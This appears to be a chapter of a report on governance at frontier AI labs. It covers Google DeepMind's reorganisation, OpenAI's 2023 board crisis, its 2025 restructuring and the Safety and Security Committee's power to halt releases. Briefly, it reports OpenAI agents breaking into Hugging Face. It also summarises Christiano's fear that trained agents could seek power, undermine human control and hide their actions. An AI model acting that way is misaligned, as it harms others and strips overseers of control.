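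The same month, Google moved a team of 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied chatbots' psychological effects on users. Its members feared that they would see less of the Gemini developers' work and lose some of their independence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Some asked to join research teams that were staying, but Google refused. The company said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them make models safer.

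Two years earlier, Google had given nearly the opposite reason for a move in the other direction. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Responsible AI teams would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Reviewers learn more when they work beside the developers, but may find it easier to disagree with them from another division. A lobbying division is an odd place to look for that independence, though, because its job is to advance Google's interests with governments.

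The condition about military work has also weakened. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed that the Pentagon could use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The DeepMind scientist Andreas Kirsch called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

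More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June after months of internal objections achieved nothing. A group of London staff began a union drive in May, the first formal attempt to unionise at a frontier AI company. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service.

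The staff are in a weak position partly because Google is so large. It employs well over 100,000 people, and Nolan found that many of them barely noticed the Pentagon deal. Researchers at a small company can threaten its survival by leaving together. Several well-known scientists left Google in the summer of 2026, including the Nobel laureate John Jumper, who went to Anthropic. Their departures hurt morale and perhaps the next model, but not the search and cloud businesses that fund DeepMind's work.

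Those businesses could also fund a more cautious approach. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do well without it. By that reasoning, holding back a dangerous model would do less harm to Google's business than to either rival's. Google has the resources that a safety-first project needs and could survive a delay of many months.

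Alphabet's board would decide whether to accept such a delay, and its duty is to the corporation and its stockholders. Directors have considerable freedom in judging what is good for a company in the long run, and could defend a delay by arguing that a catastrophe would ruin Alphabet too. That argument is weaker when most of the harm would fall on other people. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares that carry a majority of the votes, so they could stop other investors from voting out a board that chose to wait, though Brin has so far come out of retirement to help Gemini catch up with its rivals.

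## OpenAI's failed dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023

DeepMind's founders asked for a board that could overrule Google but never got one. OpenAI's board had similar power, because a nonprofit controlled the business and the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023 they announced that they had dismissed Sam Altman. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

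### The board's powers on paper

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit funded by donations. In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The Charter's most unusual promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Case-by-case agreements would settle the details, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

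OpenAI's leaders wanted to prevent a race late in AI development without time for precautions. How much the promise would help depends on how many other teams are still racing. In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, with skill and enmity both set at 1, the chance of disaster falls only from 80 to 75 percent if one of five teams drops out. If one of two teams drops out, it falls from 50 percent to zero because the remaining team has no competitor.

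The promise also relied on OpenAI's leaders to judge fairly whether a rival project was safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI, just when they had the most to lose by stepping aside. It has since become less clear whether the promise still holds. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the new company adopt the Charter. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the original plan, points out that the promise was not in the company's certificate of incorporation and so did not legally bind it. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, left the promise out and wrote only that OpenAI expected to collaborate at times with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website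 in June 2026.

Donations could not pay for the computers that OpenAI wanted. In March 2019 it created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps in later rounds (OpenAI, 2019). Returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that without a cap on investors' returns, the company might try to "capture value without bound" and release something catastrophic. Suppose a cautious plan is certain to return 50 times an investment, while a reckless one has a 10 percent chance of returning 1,000 times and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan returns 100 times the investment on average, twice as much as the cautious one. With a cap of 100 times, its average return falls to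 10 times, so the investor should prefer the cautious plan. But the cap doesn't discourage gambles with a maximum return below it.

*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces the chain of companies through which the nonprofit kept control. The nonprofit owned the general partner, the member that runs a limited partnership. The general partner also managed the subsidiary in which Microsoft held 49 percent. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came before their financial interests. The subsidiary's operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

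Only a minority of OpenAI's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A majority of directors could add or remove board members, and *Non-profit motives* describes the board as "answerable only to itself". The board also decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains that this decision would end Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology.

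Directors could use these powers well only if they knew what was happening in the company. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified about this in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. She said the structure was designed to resist pressure from investors but needed OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

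The board had shrunk from eight members in March 2019 to six by November 2023, so four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. Three members had helped to found OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent: McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

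### From the vote to the settlement

On Thursday 16 November Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field uses testimony and exhibits from the trial to describe the vote and the days that followed.

The board announced its decision on Friday. It said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work, but it gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) recorded that three more people left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

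Over the weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a competitor, would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever described the talks in sworn testimony in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the merger and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The merger would have resembled the help that OpenAI's Charter promises a safety-conscious rival, although that promise was for a rival close to AGI.

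OpenAI's employees had money at stake because they expected to sell some of their shares to investors in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. By Saturday, The Information had reported that the dismissal put the sale at risk.

On Sunday the board said in a statement that it stood by its decision, and blamed Altman's "lack of transparency". Murati refused to sign it. She was now helping Altman, and the two exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours. She told him that things looked "very bad", because the directors still refused to reinstate him and wanted a new chief executive in place that night. They chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive since Friday morning.

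By Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and all of OpenAI's employees. More than 750 employees, about 95 percent of the staff, eventually signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft if the board did not reinstate Altman. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed, three days after the board announced the dismissal he had voted for. CTech quoted his explanation at the trial: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed".

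Negotiations went on through Tuesday and produced an agreement by Wednesday 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Microsoft later got a non-voting observer seat. The nonprofit kept all its legal powers, but Aprill and colleagues presumed that the new directors would be friendlier to Altman, and doubted whether they could or would pursue the nonprofit's charitable purposes.

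### Competing explanations for the dismissal

The directors said they dismissed Altman because they could not rely on what he told them. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Field writes that Altman allegedly misled the board about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", including lies and resistance to oversight.

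The most detailed accusations came from Altman's colleagues. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Murati had supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that she described Altman in her testimony as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another".

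Altman denied trying to deceive the board. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and criticised how the directors had removed him, ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported.

Many people assumed the real dispute was about safety, though Toner later denied that the board had fired Altman to slow OpenAI down. The New York Times reported that some directors thought Altman cared too much about expansion. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a report describing how ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors to speed up or get round their own safety reviews.

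The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion. Taylor and Summers formed a committee that hired the firm to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not made removal necessary. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended. Sutskever, whom the investigators had interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he had been too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

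Even so, candour and safety are hard to separate. Murati testified that Altman had told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth. If a chief executive misleads colleagues about whether a model needs a safety review, directors cannot supervise safety, whatever they think about the right pace of development. Toner made a similar point at the time, saying that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company.

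Nadella suspected a personal conflict and testified that "jealousy" or miscommunication might have played a part. There was some ill feeling. Sutskever thought Toner's report praised Anthropic and was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to write. He had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point had supported her leaving. He also complained that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

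Yet personal rivalry does not easily explain the whole vote. Sutskever confirmed in testimony that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He had waited until several departures left most of the board "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Murati had written to Altman with her complaints in September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal. The independent directors had no shares in OpenAI and little to gain from a quarrel. Sutskever did have shares, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, so he had a financial reason to avoid damaging the company.

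Murati is a more awkward witness. She now runs another AI company, and at the trial she stood by her criticisms of Altman but called them "completely management related". Her testimony supports the directors' complaints about Altman's honesty, but not the idea that she wanted him gone because of AI's dangers.

### The board's evidence

OpenAI's lawyers used Sutskever's deposition to show how little the board had checked. Sutskever had written in his memo that Altman was pushed out of his previous job, running the startup investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also accused Altman in the memo of lying about the safety review of a model called GPT-4 Turbo, but admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed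 it.

The memo suggested other people for the directors to interview, and Sutskever could not say whether they had. He had not spoken to several of the people it named, testifying that "it didn't occur to me". Looking back, he called the board inexperienced and its process rushed, and said that second-hand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation".

None of this shows that the accusations were false. Murati later repeated some of them under oath, and the directors had spoken to her before they voted. But the board was badly placed to defend its decision to about 770 employees, most of whom had never seen the behaviour it objected to. Courthouse News reported that Nadella could not get clear answers about the board's reasons even in private, and that he called the affair "amateur city".

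### Why the board could not enforce its decision

The board could remove Altman as chief executive, but OpenAI's value lay in employees who could resign, computers that belonged to Microsoft and money that investors had not yet provided. The dismissal could therefore be undone without a court challenge.

The researchers and engineers had the most immediate power because they knew how to build the next model and the board could not make them stay. Many had personal reasons to want Altman back, and the share sale added a financial one. Aprill and colleagues remark that the letter might have meant more if its signatories had not had an interest in "cashing in" on the company's valuation. Even employees who did not much care about Altman had a reason to sign once they expected their colleagues to leave, because anyone who stayed would own shares in an almost empty company.

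Nadella's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable because it let 750 people move together to a company that had the necessary computers, instead of looking for new jobs or waiting for Altman to find funding. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. He denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. He said he wanted to reassure customers and to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

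Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Nadella told the court that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, so it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams to OpenAI. According to GeekWire, he described this as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". The dependence gave the board little leverage in practice, because Microsoft depended mostly on OpenAI's staff, and hiring them would have ended the dependence. The board also could not use its power to cut off Microsoft's licences, because that power applied only once OpenAI had reached AGI.

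Investors had leverage without voting or suing, because they could decline to buy the employees' shares or to fund the next round of computers. The agreements they had signed put the Charter ahead of their returns but did not oblige them to keep investing.

A convincing explanation might have weakened this alliance, but staff heard only one vague sentence, and Murati, the person best able to support it, said nothing. Her concerns had contributed to the decision, but after the dismissal she seemed, in Toner's words, "totally uninterested" in telling her team so. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out and wanted the board to make the decision legitimate before she would serve as interim chief executive. According to Toner, Murati did not realize that her own support would make it legitimate.

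The directors then had to consider what holding firm would achieve. OpenAI's executives had told them that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. That answer is defensible if the company is dangerous and its destruction would stop the work. But if the whole staff moved to Microsoft, they would continue the work under Altman at an ordinary company with no Charter and no nonprofit controlling it.

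Toner testified at the trial that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the directors as they weighed how to serve the nonprofit's mission, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. By giving in, the directors at least kept the nonprofit in control of OpenAI and retained one of their seats. In a 2024 podcast described in California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, Altman conceded that the board's "legal ability to fire me" had settled little in practice.

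### Would better preparation have changed the result?

Some of the board's mistakes look easy to avoid. It could have interviewed the people named in the memo, written down a few well-documented incidents and shown them to senior staff within hours. It could have made sure that Murati would defend the decision in public, or appointed someone else, and spoken to Nadella before he heard a different version from Altman. In their letter, employees attacked "the process", which suggests that a more careful one would have won over at least some of them. Sutskever had not expected staff to "feel strongly either way", so the board had apparently made no plan for a revolt.

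It might also have helped if the directors had waited for the share sale to close, because employees would already have had some of their money. But employees would still have owned other shares and wanted the price to rise.

More preparation would have increased the risk of leaks, because more people would have known about the plan. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". The majority needed the votes of all four directors who removed Altman. If one had changed sides, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have stayed. He could then have tried to replace his opponents, and he and Sutskever had already talked about Toner's departure.

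A board with more independent members could have lost a vote and still had a majority to dismiss Altman, and it could have investigated more openly. Filling the empty seats earlier would therefore have prepared the board better than any secret work in November. It might also have protected Altman, because a larger board might have wanted stronger evidence or preferred to warn him.

With firm evidence and Murati's public support, the directors would have had a reasonable chance of keeping Altman out. Some staff would still have left with him, and Microsoft would still have wanted to hire them, but fewer than 95 percent might have signed the letter calling for his return. The same preparation would have helped the board much less if it had tried to halt a profitable model against the wishes of most of the staff. To do that, the board would also have needed a second source of computing power,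 employees who could afford a fall in the share price, and a workforce that agreed with the Charter strongly enough to stay.

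## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's nonprofit still had legal control of the company after the board's defeat in November 2023. In September 2024, news broke that Altman planned to end that control. OpenAI needed far more money than it had raised, and investors in its for-profit arm could earn only capped returns. The company argued that it had to become a more conventional business to attract investors, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts.

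Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and hire staff for charitable projects in health care, education and science. It would lose its power to dismiss the chief executive or stop a release.

More than 60 California civic groups formed a coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, which wanted an independent charity to control the nonprofit's assets, according to the Economic Security Project. Another group of critics, Not For Private Gain, sent objections in May 2025. Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI in federal court by then.

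The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the most power to stop the plan, because they supervise charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the finances, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan and proposed a PBC under the nonprofit's control (Fortune, 2025).

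### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the two attorneys general agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. The table draws on a comparison by Not For Private Gain.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full control of management | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the directors and can veto safety and security decisions |
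| Mission comes before profit | Always | Not required | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent | About $130 billion, or 26 percent, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |
| Nonprofit's control of AGI | Yes | No | Only through the powers above |

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main terms. Only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors. Both the Foundation and the stockholders can remove them, but the stockholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the deal closed, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company, and employees and other investors held 47 percent.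 If every share carries one vote, stockholders other than the Foundation would need about 90 percent of their combined votes to remove a director the Foundation wanted to keep. Microsoft could therefore block such a removal by siding with the Foundation, and even if the removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", which an ordinary PBC's directors have to balance against its mission. A director who votes to delay a dangerous model therefore does not have to show that investors will gain from the delay in the long run.

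The rule is easier to get around than it looks, because a commercial argument can often be restated as an argument about the mission. Suppose a rival is about to release a competing model. The rule bars a director from voting to release OpenAI's model first to protect revenue. But the director could argue that humanity will be worse off if a less careful company takes the lead, and OpenAI's Charter lists technical leadership among its principles. A court would have trouble telling which reason motivated the director.

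The agreement also protects the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board. The SSC can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

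In exchange, the nonprofit gave up the caps on investors' returns, which were a protection against reckless gambles, and its special claim on AGI. The board can no longer end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology by declaring that OpenAI has reached AGI. An independent panel must verify any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps access to the models, including any AGI, through 2032.

Some critics also noticed that OpenAI's November 2025 tax filing left the word "safely" out of the mission statement, though every earlier filing had included it (Fortune, 2026). The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried calls the omission "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety (Gioino, *Harvard Law*, 2026). The omission would matter more if the agreements lapsed.

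California can enforce its agreement with OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written consent. Senior PBC managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter. This gives the office a regular source of information that it did not have in 2023, though it relies on OpenAI to provide that information.

### How a release decision reaches the committee

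OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make safety recommendations to the full board. Its first members included Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and the lawyer Nicole Seligman, and the retired general Paul Nakasone joined in June (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI made the SSC an independent oversight committee, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair and Altman no longer a member (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*). D'Angelo still sits on the SSC, according to Inside Philanthropy, and is the only remaining director from the board that dismissed Altman.

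Before OpenAI decides whether to release a new model, its staff test the model's capabilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets two capability thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

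The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, then recommends safeguards. OpenAI's management can accept or reject the recommendation, and the SSC oversees management's decisions on major releases (OpenAI, 2025). If management rejected a safeguard that the advisory group recommended, the SSC could insist on it or stop the release.

The PBC and the Foundation agreed to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over safety and security, but neither has published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore do not know whether each major model needs the SSC's approval or can be released unless the SSC objects. Without an approval requirement, a release could go ahead while the committee's members are still asking questions, instead of waiting for them to finish.

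It is also unclear whether managers must tell the SSC when they reject the advisory group's advice. Kolter receives all the safety information that the PBC's directors receive, but managers decide much of what goes to the directors.

It is also unclear whether the SSC has authority over models that OpenAI has not released. The agreement mentions halting a release but not a training run. However, it gives the SSC oversight of "model development and deployment", so the committee has a reasonable claim to authority over training and internal use. Unreleased models can do harm, as they did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

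The early steps are mostly company policy. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking it. Not For Private Gain (2026) objects that the new framework is weaker than the Preparedness Framework, because it largely leaves out models in internal use and does not give the Safety Advisory Group the same responsibilities. OpenAI says that the two frameworks together describe its practices and that it will keep using the older one. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, so it does not mention the split into two entities or the SSC's power to halt a release.

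A delay can also start with employees far below the committee. In September 2026, OpenAI postponed a new model after its researchers raised security concerns, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

### Musk v. Altman and the evidence on the committee

The best evidence of how the SSC has used its power comes from Musk's lawsuit. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it in its early years, claimed that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a profit-making business. He sought $150 billion, but a federal jury rejected the suit on 18 May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

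The verdict left the restructuring in place but did not settle whether the new safeguards work, which was not the subject of Musk's suit. But the trial made OpenAI's directors answer questions under oath, and Kolter testified on 12 May. He said that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions its questions or requests for more data before a final review had delayed a model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

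This is good evidence that the SSC does more than approve what management sends it, but it omits important details, including which models the committee delayed, for how long, and what changed as a result. A week's delay to finish a test does OpenAI little harm, while a three-month delay could lose it the lead over a rival. The lack of pushback might mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything that would seriously hurt the business. There is no public example of the SSC halting a release that management was determined to make.

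In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain accepted that OpenAI was complying with the term on halting releases. Its main doubts were about whether the committee was independent and well enough staffed to know when to use that power.

At the time of the restructuring, all but one of the Foundation's eight directors, Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board. These seven owe a duty to the mission when they act for the Foundation, but must weigh stockholders' interests in most of their decisions for the PBC. If they disapproved of how the PBC's board was handling safety, they would have to overrule or dismiss themselves. They must take annual training on the two sets of duties, which may help a conscientious director but doesn't remove the conflict.

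OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and advance the mission and commercial success together. This argument has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards learn more about the business than outsiders would, and the 2023 board suffered badly from not knowing what was going on. But the SSC's chair, as an observer, gets much of the same information without having to vote on the PBC's commercial affairs.

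Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the deal's first year, adds that D'Angelo owns shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement. It calls such deals self-dealing. That term is harsh, since the investment may not have affected any vote, but the shares do give D'Angelo, a member of the SSC, a personal interest in OpenAI's continued growth.

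The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the PBC. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Without their own staff, a few part-time directors would have to rely on the PBC's employees to tell them what to worry about. This is a reason for concern but doesn't prove a breach, because the Foundation may have staff it has not announced.

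The Foundation has the legal means to fix the problem. The PBC must provide the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could ask for engineers who report only to the SSC. But most of its directors also sit on the board of the PBC, which would lose those engineers.

Finally, OpenAI has not explained what counts as "safety and security". Deciding whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon clearly qualifies. Signing a contract with the Pentagon, lobbying against a safety law, and shortening testing to meet a launch date are less clear cases. If a decision falls outside the definition, the PBC's directors may weigh stockholders' interests and the SSC has no veto. Management could therefore avoid the committee in some cases by treating a decision as commercial.

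### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Yudkowsky had thought Christiano was one of the very few people a safe AGI project might be able to trust.

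Christiano (2026) gave rough subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*: 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano gave two reasons for thinking the danger was close. The first was that AI might soon do all the work of AI research. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, who would make further improvements. He argued that within six months of full automation, the field could see more progress in algorithms than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented. He thought full automation might be several months or several years away.

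The second reason is the way developers train AI agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximize the reward it gets for success. Christiano fears that such an agent could learn to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it has done if that helps it achieve its goals. He thinks recent incidents show that this risk is no longer only theoretical.

Christiano joined because he thought the company could significantly reduce the risk "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He believes an acceptable level of risk would require national and international coordination, but a single developer can still strengthen its safeguards, slow down when necessary and publish evidence about the dangers. He added that his appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

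His appointment gives the SSC a member who knows the technical subject and has said publicly how worried he is. He is an observer on the PBC's board and has no vote there. He kept his government job, where the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models. Recusal avoids a conflict of interest but takes an experienced evaluator away from part of the government's work.

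The appointment came seven weeks before Delaware's deadline. The state had given the Foundation a year from the restructuring to have at least two directors who did not sit on the PBC's board, one of them Kolter. Christiano is the second, so OpenAI met the condition. It is less clear whether he meets California's version, which requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means current in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, because he was not yet a director. OpenAI had also promised that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone.

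*OpenAI Report Card* rates the requirement as barely met. Moving an existing director off the PBC's board would have reduced the overlap directly. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors now sit on both boards, two more than when the deal closed, though a slightly smaller share of the total.

OpenAI also promised to publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain called for the first report to explain when the SSC had used its powers, what staff it had, and whether OpenAI still intended to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. No report had appeared by September 2026, and there was still no sign of one in early December, more than a month after the restructuring's first anniversary.

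### What a stock market listing would change

In June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). A listing would not by itself remove the Foundation's powers. The Foundation appoints directors through a special class of shares, and the PBC generally needs the Foundation's written consent to issue other shares that can vote in board elections. Buyers of ordinary shares would not be able to vote in those elections.

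The Foundation could give up its special shares, but it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a reduction in the shares' rights. The attorney general could use that time to go to court. The SSC has weaker protection. OpenAI must tell the attorney general about material changes to the committee's authority or its contract, but the agreement does not expressly require the attorney general to approve them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC will keep its rights after a listing.

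A listing would also make the financial loss from caution more visible. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth nearly $200 billion. If the SSC halted a major model and the share price fell by 5 percent, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion on paper, ten times the minimum it had planned to spend on charitable work over the following year. The Foundation's right to extra shares adds to the pressure, because it pays out only if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. That would make OpenAI worth over $5 trillion even without counting new shares. The SSC's members must ignore stockholders' financial interests, but they might persuade themselves that the Foundation's own money serves the mission.

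More stockholders could also sue over how the directors balanced their interests, because a much smaller stake is enough to sue in a listed PBC. OpenAI's directors could answer that they were not allowed to weigh stockholders' interests in a safety decision. The investors would have to argue that the decision was not really about safety, and that argument would depend heavily on what "safety and security" covers, which is undefined.

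Fried worries more about a committee that uses its power badly than about a timid one. He and Idan Reiter compare OpenAI to Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

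Fried sees the same pattern in Altman's dismissal, after which the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats. He thinks OpenAI's current directors are no more constrained than the 2023 directors were, though he doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon. A halt by the SSC would probably provoke less resistance than dismissing the chief executive, because it would be temporary and staff would keep their leader. But the committee would still need employees and investors to tolerate a long delay.

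Fried also told Gioino that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement if the structure lowered the price investors would pay. The attorneys general could refuse, so the SSC's power depends partly on whether these elected officials would defend it against one of California's most valuable companies.

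## The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's decisions to pause

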